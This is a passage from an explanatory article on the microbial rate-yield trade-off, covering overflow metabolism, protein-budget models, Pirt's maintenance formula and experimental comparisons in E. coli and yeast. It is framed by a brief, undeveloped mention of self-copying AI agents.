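# The trade-off between growth rate and yield in microbes, and what it implies for AI agents that copy themselves

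## What are growth rate and yield, and how can they conflict?

The growth rate of a microbial population is the speed at which it multiplies. Its yield is the amount of living material it makes from a given amount of food. Many microbes seem unable to maximize both. Some of the fastest growers release partly used food, such as acetate or alcohol, that still contains much of its energy, while microbes with higher yields often grow more slowly. The general claim, which microbiologists call the rate-yield trade-off, is that past some point growth rate can rise only if yield falls. Where this holds, a faster-growing strain can displace a higher-yield one, even though the higher-yield strain would have built a larger population from the same food. The trade-off comes up in discussions of AI because some writers expect selection to favour the AI systems that copy themselves fastest.

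### Rate, yield and appetite

Growth rate is a relative measure. Bachmann, Bruggeman and colleagues (2016), in *Public goods and metabolic strategies*, define it as the rate at which the number of organisms increases, divided by the number already there:

μ = (1/N) × dN/dt

Here N is the number of cells, t is time, and μ is the growth rate, usually given per hour. Because growth compounds, a population growing steadily at 1.0 per hour becomes about 2.7 times as large in an hour and doubles every 42 minutes. The doubling time is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by the growth rate. During steady growth, the number of cells, their total mass and their total volume all rise at the same relative rate.

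Food enters through a second equation. Yield is growth rate divided by uptake rate, as Wortel, Noor and colleagues (2018), in *Metabolic enzyme cost explains variable trade-offs between microbial growth rate and yield*, write it, where uptake rate means the food that each gram of cells takes in per hour. Turned around:

growth rate = yield × uptake rate

A cell can therefore grow faster by taking up food faster or by converting more of it into new cell material. If every cell took up food at the same speed, the cell with the highest yield would also grow fastest, and Wortel and colleagues acknowledge that one might expect rate and yield to rise together. The two conflict only if raising yield slows uptake enough to outweigh the gain. For example, a cell that raises its yield by half grows at the same rate as before if its uptake falls by a third, and more slowly if uptake falls further.

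Wortel and colleagues used a computer model of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* to calculate growth rates for several hundred chemical routes by which the cell could turn sugar into biomass. With plenty of sugar and oxygen, the fastest-growing route had a growth rate of 0.739 per hour and a yield of 18.6 grams of biomass per mole (12 grams) of carbon. The highest-yield route produced 22.1 grams per mole but grew at only 0.422 per hour. Dividing growth rate by yield shows that the fastest-growing route took in carbon about twice as quickly as the highest-yield one. But faster uptake does not always mean faster growth. A route that ferments sugar to lactate without oxygen took in carbon about three times as quickly as the fastest-growing route, but it yielded only 2.1 grams per mole and grew at 0.258 per hour, slower than either of the others.

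The worked examples below use two invented strains, F (fast) and E (efficient). One unit of food is the amount F needs to make one unit of biomass.

| | Strain F | Strain E |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate (per hour) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Doubling time (minutes) | 42 | 52 |
| Yield (biomass per unit of food) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Uptake (food per unit of biomass per hour) | 1.0 | 0.53 |

Suppose each strain has its own flask, with 100 units of food and one unit of biomass to start, and grows at full speed until the food is gone. F finishes after 4.6 hours with 101 units of biomass, while E takes 6.3 hours and ends with 151. E's biomass overtakes F's at about hour 5.8. If the strains share a flask, E can't keep growing after F has finished, because both eat from the same supply and F eats nearly twice as fast per gram.

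The simple equation leaves out upkeep, the food a cell uses to stay alive whether or not it grows. The microbiologist S. J. Pirt called this maintenance energy in 1965. Suppose a microbe uses 0.1 units of food per hour on upkeep for each unit of biomass, and turns the rest into biomass one for one. Growing at 1.0 per hour, it eats 1.1 units per hour, so its observed yield is 0.91. Growing at 0.1 per hour, it eats 0.2 units, and its observed yield drops to 0.5. When growth is very slow, speeding up therefore improves yield. Lipson (2015), in *The complex relationship between microbial growth rate and yield and its implications*, uses this to reconcile two bodies of research that seemed to contradict each other. Lipson proposes that yield rises with growth rate among starved or stressed microbes, which use much of their food on upkeep, and falls with growth rate once resources are more plentiful.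 This is why the definition of the trade-off includes the words "past some point". The figures for F and E leave out upkeep.

### Four quantities that share a name

Researchers use "yield" for several different quantities, and a result about one need not carry over to another.

The first is ATP yield. ATP (adenosine triphosphate) is a small molecule that carries energy inside cells. A cell makes it with energy released from food and spends it on building proteins, pumping substances across its membrane, moving about and so on. ATP yield is the number of ATP molecules a cell makes from one molecule of sugar. Biomass yield, the grams of cell material made per gram of food, depends as well on what the cell does with its ATP. Reding-Roman, Hewlett and colleagues (2017), in *The unconstrained evolution of fast and efficient antibiotic-resistant bacterial genomes*, write the link as a product:

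cells per glucose = cells per ATP × ATP per glucose

Some researchers assume that the number of cells made per ATP does not depend on the glucose supply, though they admit that this assumption is not ideal. A microbe could get a lot of ATP from its sugar but use most of it for upkeep, leaving little for growth. The review *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* makes the related point that the thermodynamic case for a trade-off applies to single ATP-producing reactions, whereas a cell runs a large network of reactions, only a few of which produce ATP. Establishing a trade-off between growth rate and biomass yield therefore requires experiments on whole cells.

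Numerical yield, the number of cells per gram of food, can also differ from biomass yield simply because cells vary in size. If a mutant divides when it is 20% lighter than its ancestor, the same food makes 25% more cells but no more living material. Some measurements mix the two yields. Reding-Roman and colleagues define yield in their equations as a number of cells, but they measure optical density, the cloudiness of the culture, which depends on the size of the cells as well as their number.

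Ecologists who study soils and oceans mostly speak of carbon use efficiency, the share of the carbon a microbe takes up that it keeps as biomass. Most of the rest usually leaves as carbon dioxide. In an example from *Beyond carbonate biomineralization*, a microbe with an efficiency of 0.8 breathes out 20% of the carbon it takes up. The paper puts the average loss across bacteria and their single-celled relatives, the archaea, at about half, with wide variation. The term has no single definition. *Emerging multiscale insights on microbial carbon use efficiency* notes that usage varies with the method of measurement and with the scale, from one population to a whole ecosystem.

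Aquatic researchers often use bacterial growth efficiency, which Lipson gives as biomass production divided by production plus respiration. This formula leaves out carbon that a cell takes up and then excretes partly used. Suppose a microbe absorbs ten carbon atoms, builds five into itself, respires two and excretes three as acetate. Its growth efficiency is five sevenths, or 71%, but only 50% of the carbon it absorbed became biomass. Microbes that excrete acetate or alcohol are the standard example of fast, wasteful growth, and this measure overstates how much of their carbon becomes biomass. Below, "yield" without a qualifier means biomass yield.

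### Shared food, private food and three ways of keeping microbes

Whether a cell benefits from using food efficiently depends on which cells get the food it leaves uneaten. In a well-shaken flask, food is a shared resource, and the leftovers go to whichever cell reaches them first. A resource is private when only one founder cell and its descendants can reach it, so whatever they save remains available to them. Bachmann and colleagues call the two cases public and private goods, though an economist would call the food in the flask a common-pool resource, since what one cell eats is gone for the others. They add that the distinction is less sharp in nature. Experimenters can separate the two cases in the laboratory, and most of the evidence about rate and yield comes from three kinds of culture.

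In serial transfer, the experimenter grows microbes in liquid, moves a small sample into fresh medium, lets it grow, and repeats. If each sample is a hundredth of the culture, the population has to grow a hundredfold to recover, which takes between six and seven doublings per round. The microbes share the food, which swings between plenty and scarcity unless the transfers come early. According to Bachmann and colleagues, the method selects for fast growth if the sample is taken at low density, during rapid growth. In a culture that sits for longer, selection may also favor surviving without food, tolerating changing acidity and coping with little oxygen. These experiments are easy to maintain and can run for years.

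A chemostat is a stirred vessel into which fresh medium flows steadily while culture flows out at the same rate. The food is again shared, but its concentration stays nearly constant, and low. The experimenter also sets the growth rate. If a fifth of a litre per hour passes through a one-litre vessel, a population growing more slowly than 0.2 per hour washes out. One growing faster becomes denser and eats the food down until its growth slows to 0.2. Strains in a chemostat therefore compete over how little food they need to keep up with the flow. The relevant trait is affinity, a measure of how well a microbe grows when food is very dilute. The standard description is an equation of the French biologist Jacques Monod:

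μ = μmax × S / (K_S + S)

S is the concentration of food, μmax is the growth rate when food is abundant, and K_S is the food concentration at which the growth rate is half of μmax. A low K_S means high affinity. The equation does not include yield, so a microbe can be very good at taking up scarce food but turn little of it into new cells.

Spatially divided culture gives each founding cell and its descendants their own food supply. In the version that Bachmann and colleagues describe, the experimenter disperses the medium in oil as millions of tiny droplets, with so few cells that each founder typically has a droplet to itself. Its descendants, generally no more than a hundred, eat the food in that droplet. The experimenter then pools the droplets' contents and distributes the cells, again singly, into new droplets. A founder that leaves more descendants therefore supplies a larger share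 of the next round's founders. If every droplet has had time to run out of food, growth rate makes no difference. Selection then favors numerical yield, the number of descendants, so cells can succeed by being smaller as well as by using food more efficiently.

### The older language of r and K

In 1967, before microbiologists took up the question, the ecologists Robert MacArthur and Edward O. Wilson drew a similar distinction between r-selection and K-selection. The names come from a standard equation for population growth, in which r is the growth rate of an uncrowded population and K is the carrying capacity, the size at which growth stops. They argued that without crowding, the types that harvest the most food win, even if they are wasteful. Of crowded populations, they wrote, "Evolution here favors efficiency of conversion of food into offspring" (quoted in Mallet, 2012, *The struggle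 for existence*). Reznick, Bryant and Bashey (2002), in *r- and K-selection revisited*, point out that these predictions fill a single paragraph; the long lists of "r" and "K" traits, such as body size and life span, came from later work by Eric Pianka.

Growth rate and yield only partly match r and K. Growth rate in rich medium corresponds well enough to r, but K, the carrying capacity, also depends on the food supply. Reding-Roman and colleagues write K in a food-limited culture as yield times the food supplied. Doubling the sugar at the same yield doubles K with no gain in efficiency, so K ranks strains by yield only when they all get the same food and food limits their growth. Mallet objects to treating K as a fixed limit at all. In the original form of the growth equation, the population settles at r/α, where α measures how much each additional individual slows the growth of the rest.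 Anything that raises r without changing α must therefore raise K in proportion. *Relationships between intrinsic population growth rate, carrying capacity and metabolism* (Marshall, Cameron and Loreau, 2023) shows this with an antibiotic that kills a share of the cells. The drug lowers both r and K, and bacteria that evolve resistance recover both without producing more biomass per gram of sugar.

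## Why would growing faster waste food?

Biochemists have proposed two main reasons why a cell that grows and eats faster would also use its food less efficiently. First, a chemical reaction runs only if it loses some energy, so a pathway that captures nearly all the energy in sugar runs slowly. Second, the enzymes that extract the most energy from sugar require protein that the cell could otherwise use for growth. Upkeep also lowers yield when growth is very slow.

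### The energy that drives a reaction

When a cell breaks down sugar, it captures part of the released energy in ATP and loses the rest. In 1983 Hans Westerhoff and colleagues gave a thermodynamic reason for the loss. As Lipson summarizes it, if the reaction were perfectly efficient, its products would hold as much energy as its ingredients, and nothing would drive it forward. A pathway that makes less ATP from each sugar molecule leaves more energy to drive the reaction.

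The size of the push matters because reactions run in both directions at once. Their useful speed is the forward flow minus the backward flow. Flamholz, Noor and colleagues (2013), in *Glycolytic strategy as a tradeoff between energy yield and protein cost*, use a standard formula for the share of the forward flow that remains:

net flow / forward flow = 1 − exp(ΔG/RT)

ΔG is the change in free energy, the energy that can do work. It is negative for a reaction that runs forward. R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature; at room temperature, RT is about 2.5 kilojoules per mole. If ΔG is zero, the forward and backward flows cancel. If the reaction loses 0.25 kilojoules per mole, the net flow is only about a tenth of the forward flow, and the cell needs roughly ten times as much enzyme as it would if nothing flowed backward. If the reaction loses 6.4 kilojoules per mole, the net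 flow is 92% of the forward flow.

A cell might capture only part of the energy in sugar because doing so lets it make ATP faster. In a simple model, a pathway processes sugar at a rate proportional to the share of the energy it does not capture. If it captures a share s, it makes ATP at a rate proportional to s × (1 − s), which is highest when s is one half. A pathway that captured 90% would make 1.8 times as much ATP from each sugar molecule as one that captured half, but 64% less ATP per hour.

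This argument leaves open how whole cells behave. According to the formula, a cell can reach any speed with any loss above zero if it makes enough enzyme, so the real limit may be protein. Cells can also change pathways. *Microbial Pathway Thermodynamics* (2024) reports that the energy gradient behind growth shrank as microbes grew faster, the reverse of what the simple model suggests. Those microbes respired when growing slowly and mostly fermented when growing fast, and fermentation products still hold much of the sugar's energy. The paper suggests that the simple model may work while a microbe keeps to one pathway. *Thermodynamic Limits and Optimality of Microbial Growth* (2020) reports that researchers do not agree on what "thermodynamic optimality" would mean for a whole cell.

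### Enzymes as a limited budget

When oxygen is available, *E. coli* can burn glucose completely to carbon dioxide, which gives about 26 ATP per glucose molecule. It can also break glucose down only partway and release the rest as acetate, which gives about 12. Releasing partly used food despite having oxygen is called overflow metabolism, and yeast does it too, releasing ethanol. Biologists often call the acetate route fermentation, even though some of its ATP still depends on oxygen.

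Basan, Hui and colleagues (2015), in *Overflow metabolism in E. coli results from efficient proteome allocation*, grew a common laboratory strain on a range of sugars and measured its growth rate and acetate release. At growth rates below about 0.76 per hour, the bacteria released no acetate. Above that rate, acetate release rose linearly with growth rate, and the kind of food made little difference. The results fell on the same line when the researchers used one sugar and adjusted how fast the cells could import it. On glycerol, normal cells grew too slowly to release acetate, but three mutants that grew faster on it released amounts that also fell on the line.

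To explain the line, Basan and colleagues wrote balance equations for carbon, energy and protein. In the equations below, μ is the growth rate, and φr and φf are the shares of the cell's protein that it uses for respiration and fermentation.

- **Carbon:** carbon taken up = carbon respired + carbon fermented + βμ
- **Energy:** εr φr + εf φf = σμ
- **Protein:** φr + φf = 0.19 − 0.12μ

The term βμ is the carbon that goes into new cell material, and σμ is the ATP that growth requires. The symbols εr and εf are the ATP that each pathway makes per hour for a given share of the cell's protein. The protein equation has a minus sign because faster growth leaves less protein for making ATP. A faster-growing cell needs more ribosomes, which make protein, and more enzymes for producing building materials.

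Basan and colleagues calculated εf and εr by measuring the enzymes in each pathway and the ATP they produced. The values were about 750 for fermentation (εf) and 390 for respiration (εr), in millimoles of ATP per litre per hour for a culture of standard density. Fermentation therefore makes nearly twice as much ATP as respiration from the same amount of enzyme, but it makes less than half as much from the same amount of sugar.

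The threshold follows from these numbers. Growth requires 45.7μ of ATP in the same units. A cell that makes all of it by respiration needs a protein share of 45.7μ/390, or 0.117μ. At 0.5 per hour that comes to about 6% of its protein, well within the 13% available. But the need rises with growth rate while the budget shrinks, and the two meet when

0.117μ = 0.19 − 0.12μ

which gives a growth rate of 0.80 per hour, close to the observed 0.76. Beyond that point respiration alone can't supply enough ATP, so the cell has to move some protein to fermentation. The share it needs there is

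φf = (σ + 0.12εr)(μ − μ*) / (εf − εr)

where μ* is the threshold. This is a straight line starting from zero at the threshold, the same shape as the acetate measurements.

Slow-growing cells respire rather than ferment because respiration takes less carbon. For each unit of growth, a cell in this model needs 38.9 units of carbon if it respires and 51.4 if it ferments. When carbon uptake limits growth, a respiring cell therefore grows about 32% faster. When carbon is plentiful and protein is the limit, fermentation allows faster growth. A cell that only fermented could grow at 1.05 per hour, compared with 0.80 for one that only respired. The fermenting cell would take up carbon 73% faster and have a 24% lower yield. The invented strains F and E differ by similar amounts.

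A model with several measured quantities may fit the data it came from and still be wrong, so the experiments in which Basan and colleagues changed the cells are better tests. They made some cells produce large amounts of an enzyme the cells didn't need. They removed the swimming machinery from others, since bacteria in a shaken flask don't need it. They also added small doses of chloramphenicol, an antibiotic that slows protein production and so forces the cell to make more ribosomes.

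| Change | Predicted threshold (per hour) | Measured threshold (per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Useless enzyme, 8% of protein | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Useless enzyme, 16% of protein | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| No swimming machinery | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Chloramphenicol, low dose | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Chloramphenicol, middle dose | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Chloramphenicol, high dose | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Every threshold moved in the predicted direction, but some of the tests are weaker than they look. The measurement at 16% useless enzyme has an uncertainty of ±0.22, and the antibiotic predictions use a slope fitted to the same data.

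Another experiment counts against an older explanation, that respiration has a fixed maximum and cells release the surplus sugar as acetate. When Basan and colleagues made the cell membrane leak energy, the cells released more acetate but also made more of the enzymes for respiration, so respiration had evidently not reached a fixed maximum.

All of this describes how one strain responds to changing conditions. To understand competition between a fast strain and an efficient one, we also need to know whether a cell that ferments more will outgrow an otherwise identical cell on the same food. Basan, Hui and Williamson (2017) tested this fairly directly in *ArcA overexpression induces fermentation and results in enhanced growth rates* by making *E. coli* produce extra ArcA, a protein that turns down respiration. The altered cells took up more carbon, released acetate and grew faster. The result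 supports the idea that speed and efficiency do conflict in this species. It also implies that the unaltered cells had not been growing as fast as they could.

### Two ways to split a sugar molecule

Bacteria make the same exchange of ATP for enzyme earlier in metabolism, when they split glucose into smaller molecules. Most use one of two pathways. The Embden–Meyerhof–Parnas (EMP) pathway uses two ATP per glucose molecule and makes four, a net gain of two. The Entner–Doudoroff (ED) pathway uses one and makes two, a net gain of one. Many bacteria use the ED pathway even though it yields half as much ATP.

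Flamholz and colleagues explain this by joining the thermodynamic argument to the protein budget. Because the EMP pathway captures more energy as ATP, it has less left over to drive its reactions. Even with the most favourable concentrations of chemicals inside the cell, its weakest steps lose only 2.9 kilojoules per mole, so about 30% of their forward flow runs back. The weakest steps of the ED pathway lose 6.4 kilojoules, and less than 10% runs back. The researchers estimated the enzyme each step needs by multiplying three factors:

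enzyme needed = (net flow / top speed of the enzyme) × penalty for backward flow × penalty for scarce ingredients

The last penalty matters because an enzyme that rarely meets its ingredients is idle much of the time. Flamholz and colleagues added up the steps, assuming that all the enzymes were equally good, and found that the EMP pathway needed about 3.5 times as much enzyme by weight to process the same sugar. When they used measured enzyme speeds instead, the ratio rose to about five.

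These ratios are calculated, but measurements support one part of the calculation. The model predicts that EMP enzymes make up 3 to 7% of the protein in *E. coli*, and surveys have found 4 to 6%. At the time, nobody had done a similar survey of a bacterium that relies on the ED pathway.

If the explanation is right, bacteria with another good source of ATP should be more likely to use the pathway that needs less enzyme. An oxygen-using microbe gets 25 to 30 ATP per glucose from full respiration, so losing one matters little, but a microbe that lives by fermentation alone would lose half its supply. Flamholz and colleagues looked for the necessary genes in more than 500 bacteria and archaea. Among species with at least one of the pathways, 97% of those that live without oxygen had only the EMP pathway, compared with 55% of those that need oxygen. *E. coli* remains a puzzle because it has the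 genes for both pathways and grows quickly with oxygen, yet mostly uses the one that needs more enzyme.

### When the conflict shrinks

The conflict between growth rate and yield depends on how much enzyme each pathway needs, so anything that changes that amount can change the conflict. Wortel and colleagues point out that higher yield has two opposite effects. A cell that gets more from each sugar molecule has fewer molecules to process, which reduces the amount of enzyme it needs. But it also has less energy left to drive its reactions, which increases that amount. If the reduction is larger, the same pathway can be best for both growth rate and yield.

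In Wortel and colleagues' model of *E. coli*, the trade-off between growth rate and yield nearly disappeared when oxygen was plentiful. The metabolic route that gave the fastest growth had 84% of the highest possible yield. Cells using another route grew 5% more slowly but had a 12% higher yield. When the researchers cut the oxygen concentration to a hundredth of its original level, the enzymes that use oxygen worked more slowly, and respiring cells needed many more of them. The wasteful routes then supported growth two to three times as fast as the efficient ones.

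Glucose supply and enzyme speeds also mattered. At a constant oxygen level, the fastest-growing cells in the model respired fully when glucose was scarce and released acetate when it was abundant. When glucose was extremely scarce, full respiration gave the fastest growth even at the lowest oxygen level. Slowing one enzyme in the sugar-splitting pathway greatly reduced growth on the highest-yield route but did not affect the fastest route, which does not use that enzyme. A change in one enzyme could therefore make cells give up more speed to get the highest yield.

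The model's results conflict with those of Basan and colleagues on acetate release. At the oxygen level Wortel and colleagues chose to represent ordinary laboratory conditions, the model's fastest route releases no acetate, but cells of the common laboratory strain do. Wortel and colleagues suggest that they may have set oxygen too high, underestimated how much enzyme respiration needs, or left out a limit such as space in the cell membrane. The model also predicts a yield of 18.6 grams per mole of carbon, while the measured yield is 11.8. For the laboratory strain, direct measurements of how much enzyme each route needs deserve more weight than the model. Still, acetate release may not be the best the species can do, since some wild and laboratory-evolved *E. coli* grow faster without the expected loss of yield.

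Mori, Marinari and De Martino (2017), in *A yield-cost tradeoff governs Escherichia coli's decision between fermentation and respiration*, put the effect of sugar into one formula:

μ = 0.48 / (w + ε + c × q)

Here 0.48 is the share of the cell's protein that changes with growth rate. The protein needed for ribosomes is measured by w, about 0.17, and the protein needed for metabolic enzymes by ε. The food used per unit of growth is q, or one divided by yield. The  amount of protein required to import one unit of food per hour is c, which rises as food becomes scarce because each importer then brings in less.

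Strains F and E fit this formula if F's enzyme cost is 0.25 and E's is 0.39. F's yield is 1 and E's is 1.5, so q is 1 for F and 0.67 for E.

| Import cost (c) | Growth rate of F (per hour) | Growth rate of E (per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 (plenty of food) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 (scarce food) | 0.36 | 0.41 |

F has the advantage when importing food takes few resources, because its enzymes take fewer resources to make. When importing food takes many resources, E makes up for its more resource-intensive enzymes by needing less food. The example assumes that both strains have equally good importers, which may not be true.

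Mori and colleagues found the same gradual change using a model of the whole metabolism of *E. coli*. The 2019 version of their paper places the change at growth rates between about 0.6 and 0.9 per hour, a range that includes the rate at which acetate first appears.

### The state of protein-budget theory

Biologists once treated lack of oxygen, crowding inside the cell and lack of space in its membrane as rival explanations of overflow metabolism. According to *Balancing the cellular budget* (Vibishan, Jolly and Goyal, 2025), many of these ideas have since merged into one framework, in which a cell has to divide limited food, energy and protein among its activities. *The common message of constraint-based optimization approaches* (2019) similarly concludes from mathematical models that overflow metabolism appears when two limits restrict growth at once. If sugar uptake were the only limit,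 growth rate and yield would rise together.

Biologists still disagree about whether fermentation always needs less protein. *Overflow metabolism originates from growth optimization and cell heterogeneity* (2025) cites measurements from many yeast and cancer cells in which respiration made more ATP per unit of protein, although the cells fermented anyway. The paper proposes that the better pathway depends on the food, because the enzymes that bring in and prepare sugar belong on the bill as well:

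ATP per unit of enzyme = ATP per sugar / (enzyme for uptake + enzyme for the rest of the pathway)

Suppose the rest of the pathway needs 1 unit of enzyme for fermentation and 4 for respiration. On rich food, where uptake takes 1 unit, fermentation makes 12/2 = 6 ATP per unit of enzyme and respiration makes 26/5 = 5.2. On poor food, where uptake takes 10 units, fermentation makes 1.1 and respiration makes 1.9.

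Identical cells would then switch abruptly from one pathway to the other. Real cultures change gradually, and the paper attributes this to differences between cells. If enzyme speeds vary by about 25% from cell to cell, some cells switch earlier than others, and the average across cells follows the acetate curve that Basan and colleagues measured. Two models therefore fit much of the same data for different reasons, so fitting the acetate curve isn't enough to show which one is correct.

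Cells also don't always use their protein in the way that makes them grow fastest. Vibishan and colleagues describe evidence that bacteria keep some enzymes ready for a change of food. Fast-growing *E. coli* pause longer when their food changes to acetate, because they have to run the sugar-splitting pathway in reverse. A strain that grows more slowly may therefore be better prepared for a change, whatever its yield.

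### The cost of staying alive

Fermentation explains why yield can fall when growth is fast. When growth is very slow, the main cost is maintenance, or upkeep. If a cell uses m units of food per hour on maintenance for each unit of biomass, then

food eaten per hour = μ/Yg + m

where Yg is the yield the cell would have without maintenance. Observed yield, Y, is growth rate divided by the food eaten per hour, so dividing the equation by μ gives Pirt's formula:

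1/Y = 1/Yg + m/μ

As growth slows, m/μ rises and yield falls. Yield drops to half of Yg when the growth rate equals m × Yg, because the cell then uses as much food for maintenance as for growth. The formula also predicts a straight line on a graph of 1/Y against 1/μ. Lipson reports that Pirt found this line in several experiments with continuous cultures and a different pattern in one. Later work showed that maintenance changes with growth rate, and estimates of it often include food used for other purposes, such as swimming, storage and repairing proteins.

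If Yg is constant, yield in Pirt's formula always rises with growth rate, though by less and less. Yield can fall at high growth rates only if Yg drops, as it does when a cell moves from respiration to fermentation. Suppose the earlier microbe, which uses 0.1 units of food per hour on maintenance, respires fully up to a growth rate of 0.8 per hour, with a Yg of 1. Above that rate it ferments more and more, and its Yg falls to 0.75 at 1.0 per hour.

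| Growth rate (per hour) | Yield without maintenance (Yg) | Observed yield (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

As growth rate increases, observed yield rises until the microbe starts to ferment, then falls. The microbe has the same yield at 0.4 and 0.9 per hour, but it loses more of its food to maintenance at the lower rate and more as acetate at the higher rate.

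Lipson proposed a rise and fall of this general shape across many microbes and environments. The curve is a sketch based on separate lines of research, and no single experiment has traced all of it. Drains on resources other than maintenance can also put a microbe on the curve's left side, where growth is slow and yield is low. The soil bacterium *Sorangium cellulosum* grows slowly and still has a very low yield, partly because it puts a lot of resources into making fats and signalling compounds.

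## How often are faster growers really less efficient?

In some experiments, faster-growing microbes had lower yields, while in others they had higher yields, or growth rate and yield varied independently. Much of the confusion comes from mixing up three comparisons: one strain under different conditions, different strains under the same conditions, and one lineage as it evolves. Even in the same bacteria, yield can fall as growth rate rises in one of these comparisons and rise with it in another.

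Novak and colleagues (2006) tested for a trade-off in the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE), in which Richard Lenski's group has grown twelve populations of *E. coli* on glucose since 1988. Over the first 20,000 generations, yield did not fall within each population as growth sped up, and the faster-growing populations did not have lower yields than the slower ones. But when Novak's group compared clones (strains that each descend from a single cell) from the same population, the faster ones did have lower yields. *“Ant” and “Grasshopper” Life-History Strategies in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (Spor, Wang and colleagues, 2008) reports that the trade-off appeared in three of the four populations sampled this way.

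Fink and Manhart (2023), in *How do microbes grow in nature?*, explain why such tests can disagree. When one strain grows under several conditions, its genes stay the same, so a conflict between growth rate and yield reflects how its cells work. Fresh mutants of a single strain are also good evidence about what cells can and can't do, because selection has not yet removed any of them. Strains that have already evolved are harder to interpret, because their traits depend both on which mutations arose and on which of those spread.

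### One strain under different conditions

The clearest trade-offs appear when researchers grow one strain at several speeds. Basan and colleagues did this when they measured acetate release in *E. coli*. *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* describes a similar pattern in yeast, whose yield fell in chemostat experiments as researchers raised the growth rate by increasing the flow of medium. *Laboratory evolution reveals a two-dimensional rate-yield tradeoff in microbial metabolism* (Cheng, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) plots Basan's data on one graph with measurements from chemostat cultures of a second *E. coli* strain. On that graph, yield rises with growth rate when growth is slow and falls with it when growth is fast. This is roughly the curve Lipson proposed, although the rising and falling halves come from different strains.

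Changing the amount of sugar gives a less tidy result. Reding-Roman and colleagues grew five strains of *Candida glabrata*, a yeast that infects people, at 14 glucose concentrations between 0.25 and 32 grams per litre. As they supplied more sugar, yield fell, while growth rate could rise at first and then fall. They described both with a pair of formulas:

yield = (c_hi + c_lo × pS) / (1 + pS)

growth rate = yield × Vmax × S / (k + S)

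S is the sugar concentration. The yield is close to c_hi when sugar is very scarce and close to c_lo when sugar is very abundant, and p sets how quickly the yield drops between them. The second formula multiplies yield by uptake, which follows Monod's curve, where Vmax is the highest uptake rate and k replaces K_S. The table uses the invented values c_hi = 2, c_lo = 0.2, p = 1, Vmax = 1 and k = 0.25.

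| Sugar supplied | Yield | Growth rate | Final population (yield × sugar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.84 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 2.50 |

Between 0.1 and 0.5 units of sugar, growth speeds up and yield falls, so the two trade off. Between 1 and 5 units, both fall, but the final population still more than doubles because there is five times as much sugar. Growth rate therefore trades off against final population when sugar is plentiful, and against yield when sugar is scarce. Reding-Roman and colleagues report that growth rate (r) and carrying capacity (K) conflict only in sugar-rich medium, but carrying capacity measures population size rather than efficiency.

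The same caution applies to the 2008 yeast study. Spor and colleagues grew twelve strains of baker's yeast (*Saccharomyces cerevisiae*) from bakeries, breweries and wineries in medium with 0.25%, 1% or 15% glucose. Across the three media, they found what they call a clear trade-off between growth rate and carrying capacity, with a rank correlation of −0.64. The yeasts grew slowly in the 15% medium but reached about three times the population they reached in the other two. Since that medium had fifteen times as much sugar as the 1% medium, the number of cells per gram of sugar fell to about a fifth. Biomass per gram fell less because the cells were larger. Growth rate and cells per gram therefore fell together, perhaps partly because so much sugar draws water out of the cells and stresses them.

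### Different strains on the same food

Strains compete with each other, so comparing strains on the same food is a better way to predict which will win. The evidence for a trade-off is much weaker in these comparisons.

Spor and colleagues found no correlation between growth rate and final population within any of the three media. The twelve yeasts differed instead in how they divided their material among cells. Strains that consumed glucose quickly per cell made fewer, larger cells, and Spor and colleagues named them "grasshoppers", after Aesop's fable. They named the slower strains, which made more and smaller cells, "ants". In the two poorer media, total biomass did not depend on how fast each cell consumed glucose, so the ants had a higher numerical yield without a higher biomass yield. In the richest medium, the grasshoppers made more biomass. A strain's type could also change with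 the medium, since at least four were ants at 15% glucose and grasshoppers at 1%.

The following year, the group widened the comparison to 19 yeasts from forests, fruit, human patients, laboratories and industry, grown at 1% and 15% glucose (Spor, Nidelet and colleagues, 2009, *Niche-driven evolution of metabolic and life-history strategies in natural and domesticated populations*). They measured how fast each strain grew while fermenting sugar and how much biomass it had made per gram of sugar by the end of that phase. The faster growers had higher yields in both media, and one trait accounted for 80 to 84% of the variation in the other. Forest yeasts grew about twice as fast as industrial ones and had about three times the yield.

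Part of the difference in yield may come from how Spor and colleagues estimated biomass. They multiplied the number of cells by mean cell size, and the sizes they give, roughly 5 to 6, look like diameters in micrometres. If so, the estimate undercounts the material in large cells. Using volumes would cut the forest yeasts' advantage to about twofold, which is still the opposite of a trade-off.

The trade-off that they do report at low sugar is between yield and sugar uptake. At 1% glucose, strains that took up sugar quickly had lower yields; at 15% there was no such relationship. Trade-offs of this sort turn up often in the literature and are easy to misread. Because growth rate equals yield times uptake, any two strains that grow equally fast but differ in yield must show one. Nothing follows about whether growing faster costs yield. (Spor and colleagues measured uptake per cell, which also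 depends on how big the cells are.)

Once the sugar ran out, the cells in the poorer medium switched to respiring the ethanol they had released. In this second phase, the strains that had fermented sugar with high yields did grow more slowly.

There are far more data for *E. coli*. *Resource allocation accounts for the large variability of rate-yield phenotypes* (Baldazzi, Ropers and colleagues, 2023) compiles several hundred published pairs of growth rates and yields, with yield expressed as carbon use efficiency. Many of the strains were both fast and efficient. In one set of seven strains growing on glucose, growth rates ranged from 0.61 to 0.97 per hour and yields from 0.52 to 0.66. Strain W had the highest growth rate and the highest yield in that set, and it released no acetate.

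In another pair of strains, comparing the two strains gives the opposite result from comparing growth rates within one of them. Basan and colleagues found that the strain NCM3722 releases more acetate as it grows faster, so within this strain faster growth wastes food. But on the same glucose medium, NCM3722 has both a higher growth rate and a higher yield than a second laboratory strain, BW25113. It takes up about a third more glucose and turns 60% of the carbon into biomass, compared with 50% for BW25113, so it grows about 60% faster.

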